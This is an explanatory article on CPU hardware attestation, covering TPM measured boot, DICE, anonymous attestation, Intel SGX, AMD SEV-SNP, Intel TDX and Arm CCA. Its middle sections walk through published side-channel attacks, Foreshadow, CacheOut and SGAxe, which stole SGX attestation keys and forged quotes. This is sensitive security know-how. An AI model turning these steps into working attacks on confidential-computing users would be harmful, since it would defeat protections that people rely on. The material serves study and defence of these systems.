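# Hardware attestation in CPUs: Trusted Computing Group roots of trust, Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX and Arm CCA

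## Roots of trust and attestation in the Trusted Platform Module

Hardware attestation lets a computer prove to a remote party, called the verifier, what software it is running. A component inside the machine computes a cryptographic hash of the software, a short, fixed-length fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the input changes. The component signs the hash with a private key that never leaves the hardware and sends the signed hash to the verifier over the network. The verifier checks the signature against a certificate from the manufacturer and compares the hash with the value it expects. A hash of code or configuration taken before the code runs is called a measurement, and the signed statement containing the measurements is called an attestation report.

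From 2015 onward, processor makers combined attestation with the trusted execution environment (TEE), which runs software in isolation so that the operating system, the hypervisor (the host software that creates and runs virtual machines) and the machine's operator cannot read its data. Intel SGX protects part of a single application this way, while AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX and Arm CCA protect a whole virtual machine. A customer renting a computer in someone else's data centre can use the attestation report to check, before sending any data, that the protection is real and that the right program is running inside it.

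According to *Attestations*, by de Dinechin, Bottomley and colleagues, today's attestation designs all inherit one idea from the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a cheap security chip that dates from around 2000: an isolated piece of hardware starts a chain of cryptographic checks, and everything later in the chain depends on it.

### A chip that keeps the record

The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) is a not-for-profit body that writes open standards for hardware-based security, and it says more than a billion devices contain its technology. According to the TCG's *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024), the group began in 1999 as the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, formed to develop the TPM.

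Weinhold's TU Dresden lecture course *Trusted Computing* uses an anonymity service to illustrate the problem. Users send their web traffic through a relay run by a stranger so that nobody can tell who visits which site. The service is worthless if the relay secretly keeps records. A user can ask the relay whether it does, but a modified relay program can return the same answer as an honest one, so the report has to come from something outside the software.

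A TPM has its own processor and memory, and the host computer can reach it only through a fixed set of commands. It is usually a separate chip on the motherboard, though many processors now provide the same functions in firmware. Weinhold stresses that the TPM is passive, meaning that it never inspects the host and records only what the host sends it.

The host sends it measurements while starting up, in a procedure called measured boot. The first code to run after power-on hashes the firmware, gives the hash to the TPM and only then starts the firmware. The firmware does the same for the bootloader, and the bootloader for the kernel, the core of the operating system. The TPM keeps the hashes in Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs), of which it usually has 24. Software cannot write a chosen value into a PCR. It can only "extend" one, by this rule:

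new PCR = SHA-256(old PCR || measurement)

Here || means joining two strings end to end, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function with a 256-bit output. The register stays the same size however many measurements are added, and the registers that record the boot return to their starting value only on a restart.

In an example boot with three measured stages, F, B and K are the hashes of the firmware, the bootloader and the kernel. The register starts at P0, which is all zeros.

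- P1 = SHA-256(P0 || F)
- P2 = SHA-256(P1 || B)
- P3 = SHA-256(P2 || K)

Now suppose an attacker replaces the bootloader with one whose hash is B*. The firmware is still intact and measures the bootloader before starting it, so the register moves from P1 to SHA-256(P1 || B*) instead of P2. The kernel's hash is still K, but the final value differs from P3 because the last step hashes K together with a different predecessor. The rogue bootloader controls the machine and can send the TPM any measurement. To conceal the replacement, it would need a value X that brings the register back to P3, and the only known way to find one is to guess about 2^256 times. A compromised stage can therefore falsify later measurements but cannot erase its own.

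A PCR's value also depends on the order of measurements, so measuring A and then B gives a different result from measuring B and then A. Since a PCR shows only that something changed, the host also keeps an event log in ordinary memory that lists every measurement, often with a hint such as a version number. The log needs no protection of its own because a verifier recomputes the chain from it and compares the result with the PCR. If the two don't match, someone has altered the log.

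### The quote and its keys

Attestation begins when the verifier sends the TPM a nonce, a large random number it has never used before. The TPM signs the nonce and the requested PCR values together with its attestation key. The TCG calls the signed result a quote. Without the nonce, an operator could record a quote while the machine was clean and replay it after installing other software.

An attacker who controls the operating system might write a false quote and ask the TPM to sign it as an ordinary message. To prevent this, the TPM 2.0 specification, the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), requires a fixed marker at the start of every message that the TPM composes from its own state. An attestation key can sign only hashes that the TPM has computed itself, and the TPM checks that any outside message it hashes does not begin with the marker.

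The verifier still needs evidence that the attestation key is in a real TPM, since anyone can generate a key in software. That evidence comes from the endorsement key, which is unique to each TPM and normally comes with a certificate from the manufacturer. The endorsement key is typically used for decryption, not signing, so it usually can't vouch for the attestation key with a signature. Instead, the machine sends a certificate authority its endorsement certificate and the public half of the new attestation key. The authority encrypts a secret so that only that endorsement key can recover it, and ties the secret to the identity of the attestation key. The TPM releases the secret only if it holds that attestation key. When the machine returns the secret, the authority knows that both keys are in the same genuine TPM, and it certifies the attestation key.

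A valid quote proves which code the machine loaded, but the verifier must already know whether that code is acceptable, either by keeping a list of acceptable hashes or by relying on the identity of whoever signed the code. Signatures make the list shorter, but vendors sometimes sign code that turns out to have vulnerabilities, so the Trusted Computing Group suggests recording both the hash and the signer.

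### Where checking stops

A chain of measurements has a first link that nothing measures. The TCG's name for such a component is a root of trust, one that "must be trusted because misbehavior is not detectable", as the Trusted Computing Group puts it. Attestation involves four of them:

- The root of trust for measurement takes the first measurement.
- The root of trust for storage holds the measurements where later software cannot alter them.
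- The root of trust for reporting signs them.
- The root of trust for identity proves that the device is the one it claims to be.

In an ordinary PC, the TPM handles storage, reporting and identity, but measurement has to happen on the main processor. Ideally, the root of trust for measurement would only hash the first piece of changeable code. In practice, a processor can do almost nothing until it has loaded its microcode, the low-level code that implements its instructions, and it probably cannot measure anything until its memory controller works. The Trusted Computing Group places the microcode and memory controller inside the trusted boundary, along with the processor's execution pipeline if the processor computes the hash. It declines to standardise what else belongs there because start-up differs so much between vendors. Anyone who accepts a quote is therefore trusting much of the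 processor as well as the TPM.

Manufacturers also have to choose whether to make this root updatable. Putting it in read-only memory means nobody can repair a bug in it, but allowing updates means the update mechanism must be trusted too. A separate TPM chip has another weakness, because someone with physical access can intercept or tamper with the signals between it and the processor.

One response was to start the chain later, because the firmware and bootloader are large and the machine needs them mainly to boot. AMD and Intel added instructions (skinit and senter) that put a running processor into a known state, measure a small loader into the TPM and start it. This "dynamic" root of trust removes the firmware and bootloader from the trusted computing base (TCB), the set of hardware, firmware and software whose failure would break the protection. Weinhold gives the example of OSLO, a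 small loader of about 1,000 lines.

### DICE

A TPM is too expensive for many small devices, and for them the TCG designed the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE). It needs very little hardware: a random secret unique to the device, and a latch that hides this secret until the next reset. At power-on, the first code hashes the next layer, combines that hash with the device secret, and closes the latch. The result is a new secret, which the Trusted Computing Group calls a compound device identifier. Each later layer repeats the operation:

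next secret = hash(own secret, hash of the next layer's code)

Each layer erases its own secret before handing over control. It also issues a certificate that records the next layer's measurement, so the measurements are stored in a chain of certificates rather than in a central register. The verifier follows this chain back to a certificate from the manufacturer.

Since every secret depends on all the code below it, updating a layer's firmware changes the device's keys from that layer upward. If a thief exploits a security flaw to steal a key from the old firmware, they cannot derive the repaired firmware's key, provided that the secrets beneath it stayed safe. AMD's SEV-SNP similarly signs attestation reports with a key that depends on the firmware version. The weak point is that each layer must erase its secret, because anyone who learns it can compute the secret of any successor, including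 one for code that never ran. The TCG has since specified an optional protected store, the DICE Protection Environment, so that layers no longer handle the secrets themselves.

### Attesting without a name

The endorsement key created a privacy problem because it identifies one chip. Verifiers who saw it could recognise the same computer everywhere and pool their records. A certificate authority hides the key from verifiers, but the authority can see which attestation keys belong to which chip, and everyone has to trust it. Camenisch (2007) notes in *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* that a TPM could in principle use its endorsement key to authenticate its attestation key, but users want their privacy protected.

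Version 1.2 of the TPM specification adopted Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA), a cryptographic scheme by Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen. The TPM chooses a secret number f, and an issuer that has checked the endorsement key signs f without seeing it. The TPM can then prove to any verifier that it holds the issuer's signature on some secret, without revealing the signature or the secret. Even the issuer cannot recognise the TPM from such a proof. In *Direct Anonymous Attestation*, the abstract of a talk on the scheme, Chen notes that the security proof relies on two standard assumptions about hard problems in number theory and treats the hash function as ideal.

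Each proof also contains a pseudonym, in simplified form N = z^f, for a base number z. If z is chosen at random for each proof, nobody can link two proofs. If a verifier requires the same z every time, it can recognise a returning TPM but still cannot identify it. The pseudonym also allows limited revocation. When someone extracts f from a TPM and publishes it, verifiers can compute z^f and reject any proof with a matching pseudonym. This check does not work if the extracted f is kept secret. For SGX, Intel later used a different scheme, EPID, which *Enhanced Privacy ID* (Brickell and Li, 2009) describes as anonymous attestation for hardware devices.

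DAA has also been hard to specify correctly. Camenisch, Chen and colleagues found in *One TPM to Bind Them All* that TPM 2.0's DAA interfaces did not permit a security proof and that the published proofs were wrong.

### Who checks whom

In 2023, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published a common vocabulary for attestation. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, divides the work into roles. The attester is the device that produces evidence about itself, such as a quote. The verifier appraises the evidence. The relying party acts on the verifier's result, for example by releasing health records or the key to a machine-learning model. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, certifies that the attester's hardware can be trusted to produce evidence.

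The messages can take two routes. In the "passport" model, the attester gets a result from the verifier and shows it to relying parties, but the result doesn't reflect flaws discovered after it was issued. In the "background-check" model, the relying party receives the evidence and passes it to the verifier. De Dinechin and colleagues think the background-check model generally suits confidential computing better because it lets the data's owner withdraw access at any time.

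### The TPM in 2026

The current specification, version 185, appeared in March 2026 and adds two algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers, which could break the RSA and elliptic-curve keys that TPMs have relied on. The Trusted Computing Group assigns ML-KEM, which protects secrets in transit, to endorsement keys, and ML-DSA, a signature scheme, to attestation keys. In August, the group's *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* (2026) defined what a chip must support to count as ready, but the programme to certify such chips was not yet open.

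A more immediate problem emerged the same month in the reference code that the TCG publishes and many vendors build on. Two Intel researchers, Liran Perez and Zecharye Galitzky, found that every revision up to version 184 failed to properly separate the storage for keys from the storage for hash computations in progress. The TCG's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026) rates the flaw, CVE-2026-6726, at 7.9 out of 10. An attacker could get a certificate authority to certify a falsified attestation key and then sign any quote with it. AMD and Intel have affected products, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026), and several vendors have released fixes.

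The attack requires privileged access to the machine, but this is less reassuring than it would be for most software flaws, because the person with that access is often the one whose honesty the quote is supposed to check. The Trusted Computing Group describes a check on the TPM's answer that lets certificate authorities detect a falsified key even when the TPM still has the flaw.

### What a TPM leaves exposed

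Even a flawless TPM can only report a machine's state, not prevent the machine from entering it. The TCG's rules allow any state, including an insecure one, as long as the machine reports it accurately. Beyond reporting, the TPM can "seal" a secret, such as a disk-encryption key, so that it releases the secret only when the PCRs hold chosen values. But the PCRs describe software as it was when it loaded. If an attacker later breaks into the kernel through a bug in its network code, the PCRs do not change and the next quote shows no sign of the attack. Linux can extend measurement to each file as a program opens it, which covers more software but still does not capture what happens to a program once it is running.

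A TPM also does not hide anything in the computer's main memory. That was tolerable when the owner of a machine wanted to know whether outsiders had tampered with it, but it leaves a customer who rents a virtual machine unprotected from a host they distrust. Cloud providers can give each virtual machine a virtual TPM, but this is software, and it is only as trustworthy as the layer underneath, often the provider's own host system. De Dinechin and colleagues point to a demonstration in which a host administrator reads a password from the memory of an ordinary workload, which a correct quote from that machine would not have prevented.

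## Intel SGX and the theft of its attestation keys

Intel released Software Guard Extensions (SGX) in 2015 with its Skylake processors. An application puts its sensitive code and data in an enclave, which no other software on the machine can read or change. The processor encrypts enclave data before it leaves the chip for main memory. The original design also prevented the host from swapping in an older copy of the data, a guarantee called freshness, but Intel later dropped this guarantee on servers.

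Trusting a program through a TPM means evaluating everything the machine loaded beneath it, as Anati, Gueron and colleagues (2013) point out in *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing*, Intel's paper on the SGX design. With SGX, the TCB includes only the processor's hardware and firmware and the software inside the enclave. The operating system still starts the enclave and manages its memory, so it can refuse to run the enclave but should not gain any information from it. The design does not protect against side channels, which leak secrets through timing, caches and other effects of a running computation.

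### From enclave to quote

Untrusted software builds an enclave by loading it one page (a small block of memory) at a time. The processor logs each page's contents, location and security flags, and hashes the log with SHA-256. It finalizes the hash before the enclave starts running and holds it in MRENCLAVE, a register that ordinary software cannot write to. A second register, MRSIGNER, holds a hash of the public key of whoever signed the enclave, usually its developer. A verifier can therefore accept either one exact build or any enclave from a developer it trusts.

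Suppose a company wants to send a decryption key to its enclave on a rented server. In the original design, the exchange goes like this:

1. The company sends a nonce.
2. The enclave generates a fresh pair of keys. It hashes the new public key together with its response to the nonce, and passes the hash to a processor instruction called EREPORT.
3. EREPORT produces a local report containing MRENCLAVE, MRSIGNER, the security level of the hardware and the enclave's hash. It adds a message authentication code, a kind of checksum that only someone with the right secret key can compute or check. Only the processor and the enclave receiving the report can obtain that key, so the report proves nothing to anyone outside the machine.
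4. The receiving enclave is Intel's own Quoting Enclave. It checks the code and replaces it with a signature from the attestation key. The result is a quote.
5. The company forwards the quote to Intel's attestation service, which checks the signature and returns a signed verdict. The company then compares MRENCLAVE with the value it expects, checks the nonce, and encrypts the decryption key so that only the enclave can read it.

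The attestation key has to survive a restart, so the Quoting Enclave "seals" it by encrypting it and storing it on an ordinary disk. The processor derives the encryption key, called the sealing key, from a secret in the chip and the enclave's identity. After a restart, it can derive the same sealing key for the same enclave.

SGX has a counterpart for each of the Trusted Computing Group's four roots of trust, but none of them matches exactly.

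| Root of trust | Counterpart in SGX | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The instructions that build and hash an enclave | They measure one enclave and ignore how the machine started |
| Storage | MRENCLAVE, MRSIGNER and the sealing keys | The attestation key sits on disk in encrypted form |
| Reporting | EREPORT and the Quoting Enclave | The Quoting Enclave is software |
| Identity | The attestation key | It shows that the processor is genuine but not which processor it is |

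The reporting row matters most for the key thefts that followed. A separate TPM chip keeps its keys away from the main processor, so a flaw in the processor does not expose them. SGX protects the Quoting Enclave's attestation key with the same isolation that the enclave's quotes certify. Any flaw that lets an attacker read enclave memory can therefore also expose the key that signs those quotes.

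### One public key, many private keys

To stop verifiers from tracking processors by their keys, Intel had the processors sign quotes with Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), an extension of the TPM's Direct Anonymous Attestation. In EPID, one public key matches many private keys, one for each processor in a group. A verifier can tell that a member of the group signed a quote, but in the fully anonymous mode it cannot tell which member, or whether two quotes came from the same one. As in the TPM's scheme, the issuer, Intel, does not know the private keys.

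This anonymity makes it hard to revoke a stolen key. Verifiers can still reject a key that has become public, as they can with the TPM. Brickell and Li added a second method for keys that Intel has reason to suspect but has never seen. Every EPID signature contains a base B and a pseudonym K = B^f, built like the TPM's from the signer's secret f. Intel puts the pair from a suspicious signature on a list, and every later signer must prove, for each listed pair (B', K'), that

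K' ≠ B'^f

without revealing f. Honest processors can do this and the thief can't. However, someone first has to work out that a particular signature came from a stolen key, and it looks just like any other. A careful thief could go unnoticed for a long time.

*CacheQuote*, by Dall, De Micheli and colleagues, showed that EPID's privacy also had a flaw in practice. The researchers took control of the operating system on a Dell laptop with a Skylake processor and watched the cache while the Quoting Enclave signed. From the cache they learned the approximate length of a random number in each signature, and from many signatures they recovered enough of the long-term private key to link the machine's quotes to one another. The attack also requires reading the signatures, which the Quoting Enclave encrypts for the attestation provider, so the researchers substituted their own encryption key. Since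 Intel was the only provider at the time, only Intel could have used the attack against real users.

### Foreshadow

To save time, processors predict which instructions will come next and run them before they finish checking whether those instructions are allowed. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, the small, fast memory on the chip. In early 2018, the Meltdown attack used such traces to read the operating system's memory. SGX appeared safe from Meltdown because a program that reads enclave memory from outside gets a dummy value.

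In August 2018, Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues published *Foreshadow*, an attack that gets around the dummy value and reads an enclave one byte at a time. *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* (2019) explains the attack's three stages.

First, the attacker gets the secret into the L1 cache, the level closest to the processor core, where enclave data is unencrypted. An attacker who controls the operating system can do this without the victim enclave running, by using an SGX instruction that brings a page back into protected memory and decrypts all 4 kilobytes of it into the cache.

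Next, the attacker marks the page as absent from memory and tries to read it. The read fails before the processor reaches the step that would substitute the dummy value. Meanwhile, the processor has read the real byte from the L1 cache and passed it to the instructions it is running ahead of time. These instructions use the byte, a number from 0 to 255, to choose which of 256 slots in the attacker's array to load.

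The processor then detects the failure and discards the instructions, but the chosen slot stays in the cache. The attacker times a read from each slot, and the slot that reads fastest gives the value of the byte.

Unlike earlier attacks of this kind on SGX, Foreshadow did not need a weakness in the victim's code, and its basic version did not require administrator privileges. Van Bulck and colleagues report that Intel confirmed Foreshadow affected every SGX-capable Core processor of the Skylake and Kaby Lake generations, but not the Atom family.

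The team then attacked Intel's own enclaves. They read the Quoting Enclave's sealing key and used it to decrypt the attestation key stored on disk. They signed quotes with the attestation key for code running outside SGX, and Intel's attestation service approved the quotes. They also extracted secrets from the Launch Enclave, which controls what other enclaves may run.

### What a verifier sees

Suppose the company in the earlier example faces an attacker who holds one stolen attestation key. The company sends its nonce as before, but an ordinary program running outside any enclave responds. The program generates a pair of keys and copies the genuine enclave's MRENCLAVE and MRSIGNER, which are not secret. It adds the correct hash of the nonce response and its own public key, then signs all of this data with the stolen key.

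The company forwards the quote to Intel's attestation service, which approves it because the group signature is valid, the key is not on any revocation list and the group is up to date. The company finds the measurement it expected and the nonce it sent, so it encrypts its decryption key in a form the attacker can decrypt.

All of these checks work as designed. The forgery differs from a real quote only in where the signing key was at the time, which a verifier cannot tell from the signature. EPID's anonymity makes the damage much wider. Van Bulck and colleagues note that the same key can serve any number of fake enclaves, and verifiers cannot tell that they share it. An attacker can steal the key from their own computer and use it against people whose machines are secure. They can also intercept all traffic between a real enclave and its user, and read and alter it.

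### Intel's first repair, and SGAxe

Intel had planned for flaws with a process it calls TCB recovery. Each EPID key is tied to a particular version of the processor's firmware. A security fix raises the security version number, a counter the processor uses when it derives keys. The updated machine then receives a new attestation key in a new group, and Intel marks the old group as outdated. Replacing the whole group avoids the anonymity problem because nobody has to find the stolen key.

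Anjuna, which sells software for SGX, says that after Foreshadow Intel issued microcode that clears the L1 cache when the processor leaves an enclave, and that it also raised the security version number and invalidated the old EPID group. Foreshadow's discoverers described the flaw as an implementation bug that left the architecture of SGX intact.

In June 2020, a second team, van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues, showed in *CacheOut and SGAxe* that an attacker could still steal the attestation key from a machine with all of Intel's fixes. Processors by then cleared certain internal buffers that had leaked data in earlier attacks, but an attacker could refill them. After the processor clears a buffer, the attacker loads enough of their own data into one part of the cache to push the victim's data out through that buffer, and reads it there.

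This method, CacheOut, leaked 2.85 kibibytes per second, about 29,000 times the rate of an earlier attack against the same defences. It also let the attacker choose which data to leak. In a demonstration on the *CacheOut* website, the team recovered another program's private RSA key in about 50 seconds.

SGAxe applies the same attack to SGX. The researchers extracted an attestation key from the unmodified Quoting Enclave that Intel had compiled and signed, running on a fully updated machine. The Hacker News (2020) noted that Intel's attestation server trusted this machine. The researchers then set up a Twitter bot that signed a quote for anyone who sent it a tweet, and it signed more than 100 in two hours. To prevent abuse, they used a fixed MRSIGNER value in these quotes, so a verifier that checked the signer would have rejected them.

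They used the messaging app Signal to show what a real attacker might do. Signal encrypts backups of users' contacts with a key derived from a PIN, often just four digits, and a random 256-bit seed. Enclaves on Signal's servers store the seeds and limit the number of PIN guesses. The enclaves copy their records to one another. An attacker with access to this network could use a stolen attestation key to pass off an ordinary program as a new replica, request a copy of the records and read the seeds. The attacker could then guess PINs without limit, and a four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possibilities. The attack would require access to Signal's systems or the power to compel its staff, but the enclaves are meant to protect against attackers in that position.

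Foreshadow and CacheOut, the attack SGAxe builds on, both exploited implementation bugs, so SGAxe is consistent with the claim that Foreshadow was only an implementation bug. But that claim is less reassuring after SGAxe, because the next bug of this type can expose the attestation key again as long as the key sits in memory that the main processor protects.

### How long a stolen key stays good

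The SGAxe key kept passing Intel's checks for a month after the paper came out. Van Schaik and colleagues blame how SGX fixes are delivered. An operating system can load new microcode, but Intel told a customer that SGX fixes needed microcode that loads earlier, from the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine, so owners had to wait for the computer's manufacturer to release a BIOS update and then install it. If Intel had revoked the old keys immediately, attestation would have failed for honest users without the update as well as for anyone using the stolen key.

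Intel's service could therefore return an intermediate result, GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE, which meant that the signature was valid but the platform was behind on updates. Intel's documentation, as reproduced on the company's forum, let the service provider decide whether to trust the quote. Accepting outdated machines avoids shutting out paying customers, but it also lets in anyone with a key stolen through a known flaw.

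*How Stuff Gets eXposed*, better known as the SGX.Fail study, examined how this worked out in the Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its users' data private, and PowerDVD, a film player that uses SGX for copy protection. Neither vendor could meet its security goals, and PowerDVD accepted outdated machines. Sahira_Intel, a moderator on Intel's forum, announced that the company would postpone enforcing a set of 2022 updates through attestation, possibly until April 2023. The moderator cited feedback from partners and technical problems on some products.

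The window has since grown. Verifiers rely on a list of current firmware versions signed by Intel, and old and new lists both remain valid for a time. Beekman (2025), in *Act now*, a post for the security company Fortanix, reports that this overlap used to last at most six weeks but rose to six months for the recovery of March 2024 and 12 months for that of November 2024. During the overlap, a cloud provider could delay a security update and present the older list, and verifiers relying only on Intel's root certificate could not tell. In April 2025, after Fortanix raised the problem, Intel began publishing signed numbers that distinguish the lists.

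The 12-month window remains the default. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, the requirements published on 12 August 2025 became standard only on 12 August 2026, although a verifier could request them from the first day. A verifier that keeps the default may therefore accept a machine with a flaw that has been public for nearly a year.

Intel has made the updates easier. On supported systems, an operating system can now load some microcode fixes, shut down all enclaves and renew the security version number without a new BIOS, though other fixes still need one.

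### From EPID to certificates

In 2018, Intel introduced a second form of attestation, the Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), which uses ECDSA, a standard signature scheme, instead of EPID. Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (2018) explains that large companies had asked to run their own attestation services. Intel's *DCAP ECDSA Orientation* adds that some customers did not want to hand trust decisions to a third party, and that others had requirements that conflicted with EPID's privacy properties. A data centre operator has little reason to hide which of its own servers signed a quote.

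With DCAP, Intel issues a certificate for a key in each processor. On the server, an Intel enclave uses that key to certify the Quoting Enclave's attestation key, which signs the quotes. A verifier follows this chain up to Intel's root certificate. The verifier downloads the certificates, revocation lists and lists of current firmware from Intel and can store them, so it does not have to send each quote to Intel.

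Since the certificate belongs to a single platform, Intel can revoke one machine without affecting the others, and a verifier could notice the same platform appearing in too many places. This removes the feature of EPID that made a single stolen key so dangerous, but it does not prevent theft, and a thief who uses a key sparingly may still escape notice.

Intel's newer server chips, starting with the third generation of Xeon Scalable processors, support only DCAP. On 2 April 2025, Intel shut down the EPID attestation service, saying that many of the products that used it were no longer supported.

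Intel has also dropped SGX from its newer consumer processors. On Intel's list of platforms that support SGX and TDX, the most recent desktop Core family is the 11th generation, and almost all the newer chips are Xeons for servers and workstations. On those servers, SGX now also supports TDX, which uses an SGX enclave to sign the quotes for whole virtual machines.

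## Confidential virtual machines and the Confidential Computing Consortium

Developers who use SGX must decide which part of their application belongs in an enclave, then write or adapt that part to run there. A confidential virtual machine is a TEE that holds a whole virtual machine, including the operating system, so existing software can run in it unchanged. In *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia*, Li (2025) had high school students rerun the analyses of published papers in TDX virtual machines on a commercial cloud. None had used a TEE before, but most succeeded after a short introduction, at an average cost of $1.35 to $1.80 per paper.

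Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026) write in *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* that the move away from enclaves began around 2019, followed by AMD's SEV-SNP in 2020 and Intel's TDX in 2021.

### What the move cost

The first drawback is a larger TCB. An enclave's owner has to trust only the code inside it, while the owner of a confidential virtual machine also has to trust its kernel, drivers, system services and administrators. Microsoft's *Shrinking the trusted computing base for sensitive cloud workloads* (2026) gives the example of a signing service that holds a company's most valuable key but shares a machine with logging agents and web routers that never need it. Microsoft plans to let customers move such a component into a small SEV-SNP "child" machine, which it calls a confidential enclave, launched by a larger virtual machine. Customers would have to divide their applications,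 as they did with SGX, but would not need special programming tools.

SEV-SNP and TDX also lack the tree of checksums that the first version of SGX used to detect old data in memory. The tree held a counter for every block of enclave memory, and its top stayed on the processor chip, so an older, once-valid copy of a block failed the check. But the tree took up memory and slowed down reads. The first SGX machines had only 128 megabytes of protected memory, while a virtual machine can need hundreds of gigabytes. Intel dropped the tree when it brought SGX to large servers.

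SEV-SNP encrypts each block of memory using the virtual machine's key and the block's physical address, so a block copied to another address does not decrypt correctly. The encryption does not vary over time, however, so old ciphertext put back at its original address does. AMD prevents the hypervisor from putting it back by controlling which software can write to a page. These controls do not stop a memory interposer, a circuit between a memory module and its socket, because it changes the data after the data leaves the processor.

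In *AMD SEV-SNP*, Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) point out that the design relies on whoever hosts the hardware not to attack it physically. In a cloud, the host is usually the company whose hypervisor the design treats as hostile.

### AMD SEV-SNP

AMD developed SEV-SNP in stages. The original SEV encrypted each virtual machine's memory with a separate key but exposed the processor's registers whenever the virtual machine paused. SEV-ES encrypted the registers too. SEV-SNP added protection against a hypervisor tampering with the encrypted memory.

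The AMD Secure Processor is a small Arm-based processor on the same chip as the main cores. It starts before them and runs its own firmware. It generates the encryption keys, measures each virtual machine at launch and signs the attestation reports. The hypervisor can send it commands but cannot read its internal state. As a separate processor, it resembles a TPM more than it resembles SGX's Quoting Enclave, which runs on the main cores.

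With encryption alone, the hypervisor could still choose which physical page is mapped to each address in the guest (the virtual machine). The Reverse Map Table limits that choice. It has a 16-byte entry for every 4-kilobyte page of physical memory, recording which guest owns the page, the guest address where it belongs and whether the guest has accepted it. The processor checks the entry whenever a guest uses its private memory and whenever the hypervisor tries to write to a guest's page.

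Suppose a guest stores a secret at its address A, in physical page X, and the hypervisor tries to make the guest read page Y instead. The hypervisor can assign Y to A, but the hardware then marks Y as not accepted. When the guest next reads A, the processor raises an exception. The guest has already accepted a page for A, so the exception means that the hypervisor has swapped the page, and the guest should shut down. If the guest accepted Y as well, the hypervisor could switch between the two pages at will.

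The launch measurement works like a PCR. As the Secure Processor loads each page, it updates a running hash, in simplified form:

new digest = SHA-384(old digest || hash of the page || guest address || page type || permissions)

In a typical setup, the final digest covers the virtual firmware, the kernel, the initial files it loads, its command line and the starting state of the processor, but not anything the guest loads later. The owner has to calculate the expected digest in advance, which requires every build to be identical, because even a timestamp embedded in one of the files would change the digest.

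A guest can request a report at any time and include 64 bytes of its own data, such as a hash of a nonce and a public key. The verifier checks the report's signature through a chain of certificates. AMD's root key signs a key for each processor family, and the family key signs a certificate for each chip's key, the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). Cloud providers that don't want to reveal which chip a customer is using can sign with an alternative key, the VLEK, which AMD issues to the provider.

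### A key for each firmware version

Earlier versions of SEV listed the firmware version in each attestation report but signed the reports with the same key for all versions. Shen and Qin (2026) explain in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that an attacker could install old firmware with a known flaw, use the flaw to extract the key, and then sign reports claiming to come from the newest firmware. Fixing the flaw in newer firmware did not prevent this attack because AMD could not replace the key.

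With SEV-SNP, the key depends on the firmware's security version number, which runs from 0 to 255. Each chip has a secret root seed, which serves as the seed for version 255. Hashing it once gives the seed for version 254, and so on down:

T255 = root seed

T(n−1) = hash(T(n))

On a chip with version 3 firmware, the code built permanently into the Secure Processor hashes the root seed 252 times to get T3, the seed for version 3, and erases the seeds for all higher versions. The chip can hash T3 once more to get T2, the seed for version 2. To get T4, the root seed hashed 251 times, it would have to reverse the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

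If an attacker breaks into version 3 and steals everything it holds, AMD can release version 4, whose key the attacker cannot compute. Verifiers that require version 4 or later are then safe from forgeries. The full scheme repeats this process for the Secure Processor's bootloader, the SEV firmware and the main processor's microcode, so the final key depends on all three version numbers.

AMD deliberately lets new firmware derive the keys of older versions. New certificates take time to become available after an update, and until then the machine can keep signing with the previous version's key. The attestation report therefore lists the running version separately from the version used to derive the signing key.

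Shen and Qin compare AMD's scheme to DICE, which also hides the root secret from later firmware. But DICE ties each derived secret to the next layer's code, while AMD ties it only to a version number. An attacker who ran their own code as version 255 could derive the keys for every version, so AMD's scheme relies on the chip rejecting firmware that AMD has not signed. It also relies on the root seed staying secret, and Shen and Qin have extracted that seed from the first generation of SEV-SNP processors.

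### Intel TDX

Intel calls its confidential virtual machines trust domains. It uses the TDX module, Intel-signed software that runs on the main cores rather than on a separate processor, in a special mode closed to the hypervisor. The hypervisor has to go through the module to create or run a trust domain. The specification Intel (2026) updated in November lists separate sets of functions for the host and the guest.

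The TDX module measures the guest's initial contents into the MRTD register. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) matches MRTD to PCR 0, which covers the virtual firmware. TDX also has four runtime measurement registers (RTMRs), which work like PCRs. The first records the firmware's configuration, the second records the kernel and its boot settings, the third records applications, and the fourth is reserved. SEV-SNP has no equivalent to these runtime registers of its own.

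To get a quote, the guest first obtains a local report containing these measurements and up to 64 bytes of its own data. An SGX enclave on the same machine, the TD Quoting Enclave, checks the report and signs the quote with its attestation key. A verifier authenticates that key through Intel's certificates, as in DCAP.

TDX therefore depends on SGX even when the customer never uses an enclave. An attacker who steals the attestation key from the Quoting Enclave can sign quotes for trust domains that do not exist, even if the TDX module has no flaws. Rezabek and colleagues note that recent physical attacks on SGX's attestation keys also affect TDX.

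### Arm CCA

Arm processors already had TrustZone, which divides a machine into a normal world and a secure world. Linaro, which develops software for Arm chips, explains that the secure world is a single domain, usually controlled by the platform vendor, and cannot accommodate many cloud customers who distrust one another and the host. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) adds a realm world for confidential virtual machines, called realms, and a root world for the most trusted firmware.

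The host's hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time, but firmware called the Realm Management Monitor (RMM) protects the realms and measures them. Each realm has one register for its initial measurement and four that it can extend while running, an arrangement similar to TDX's.

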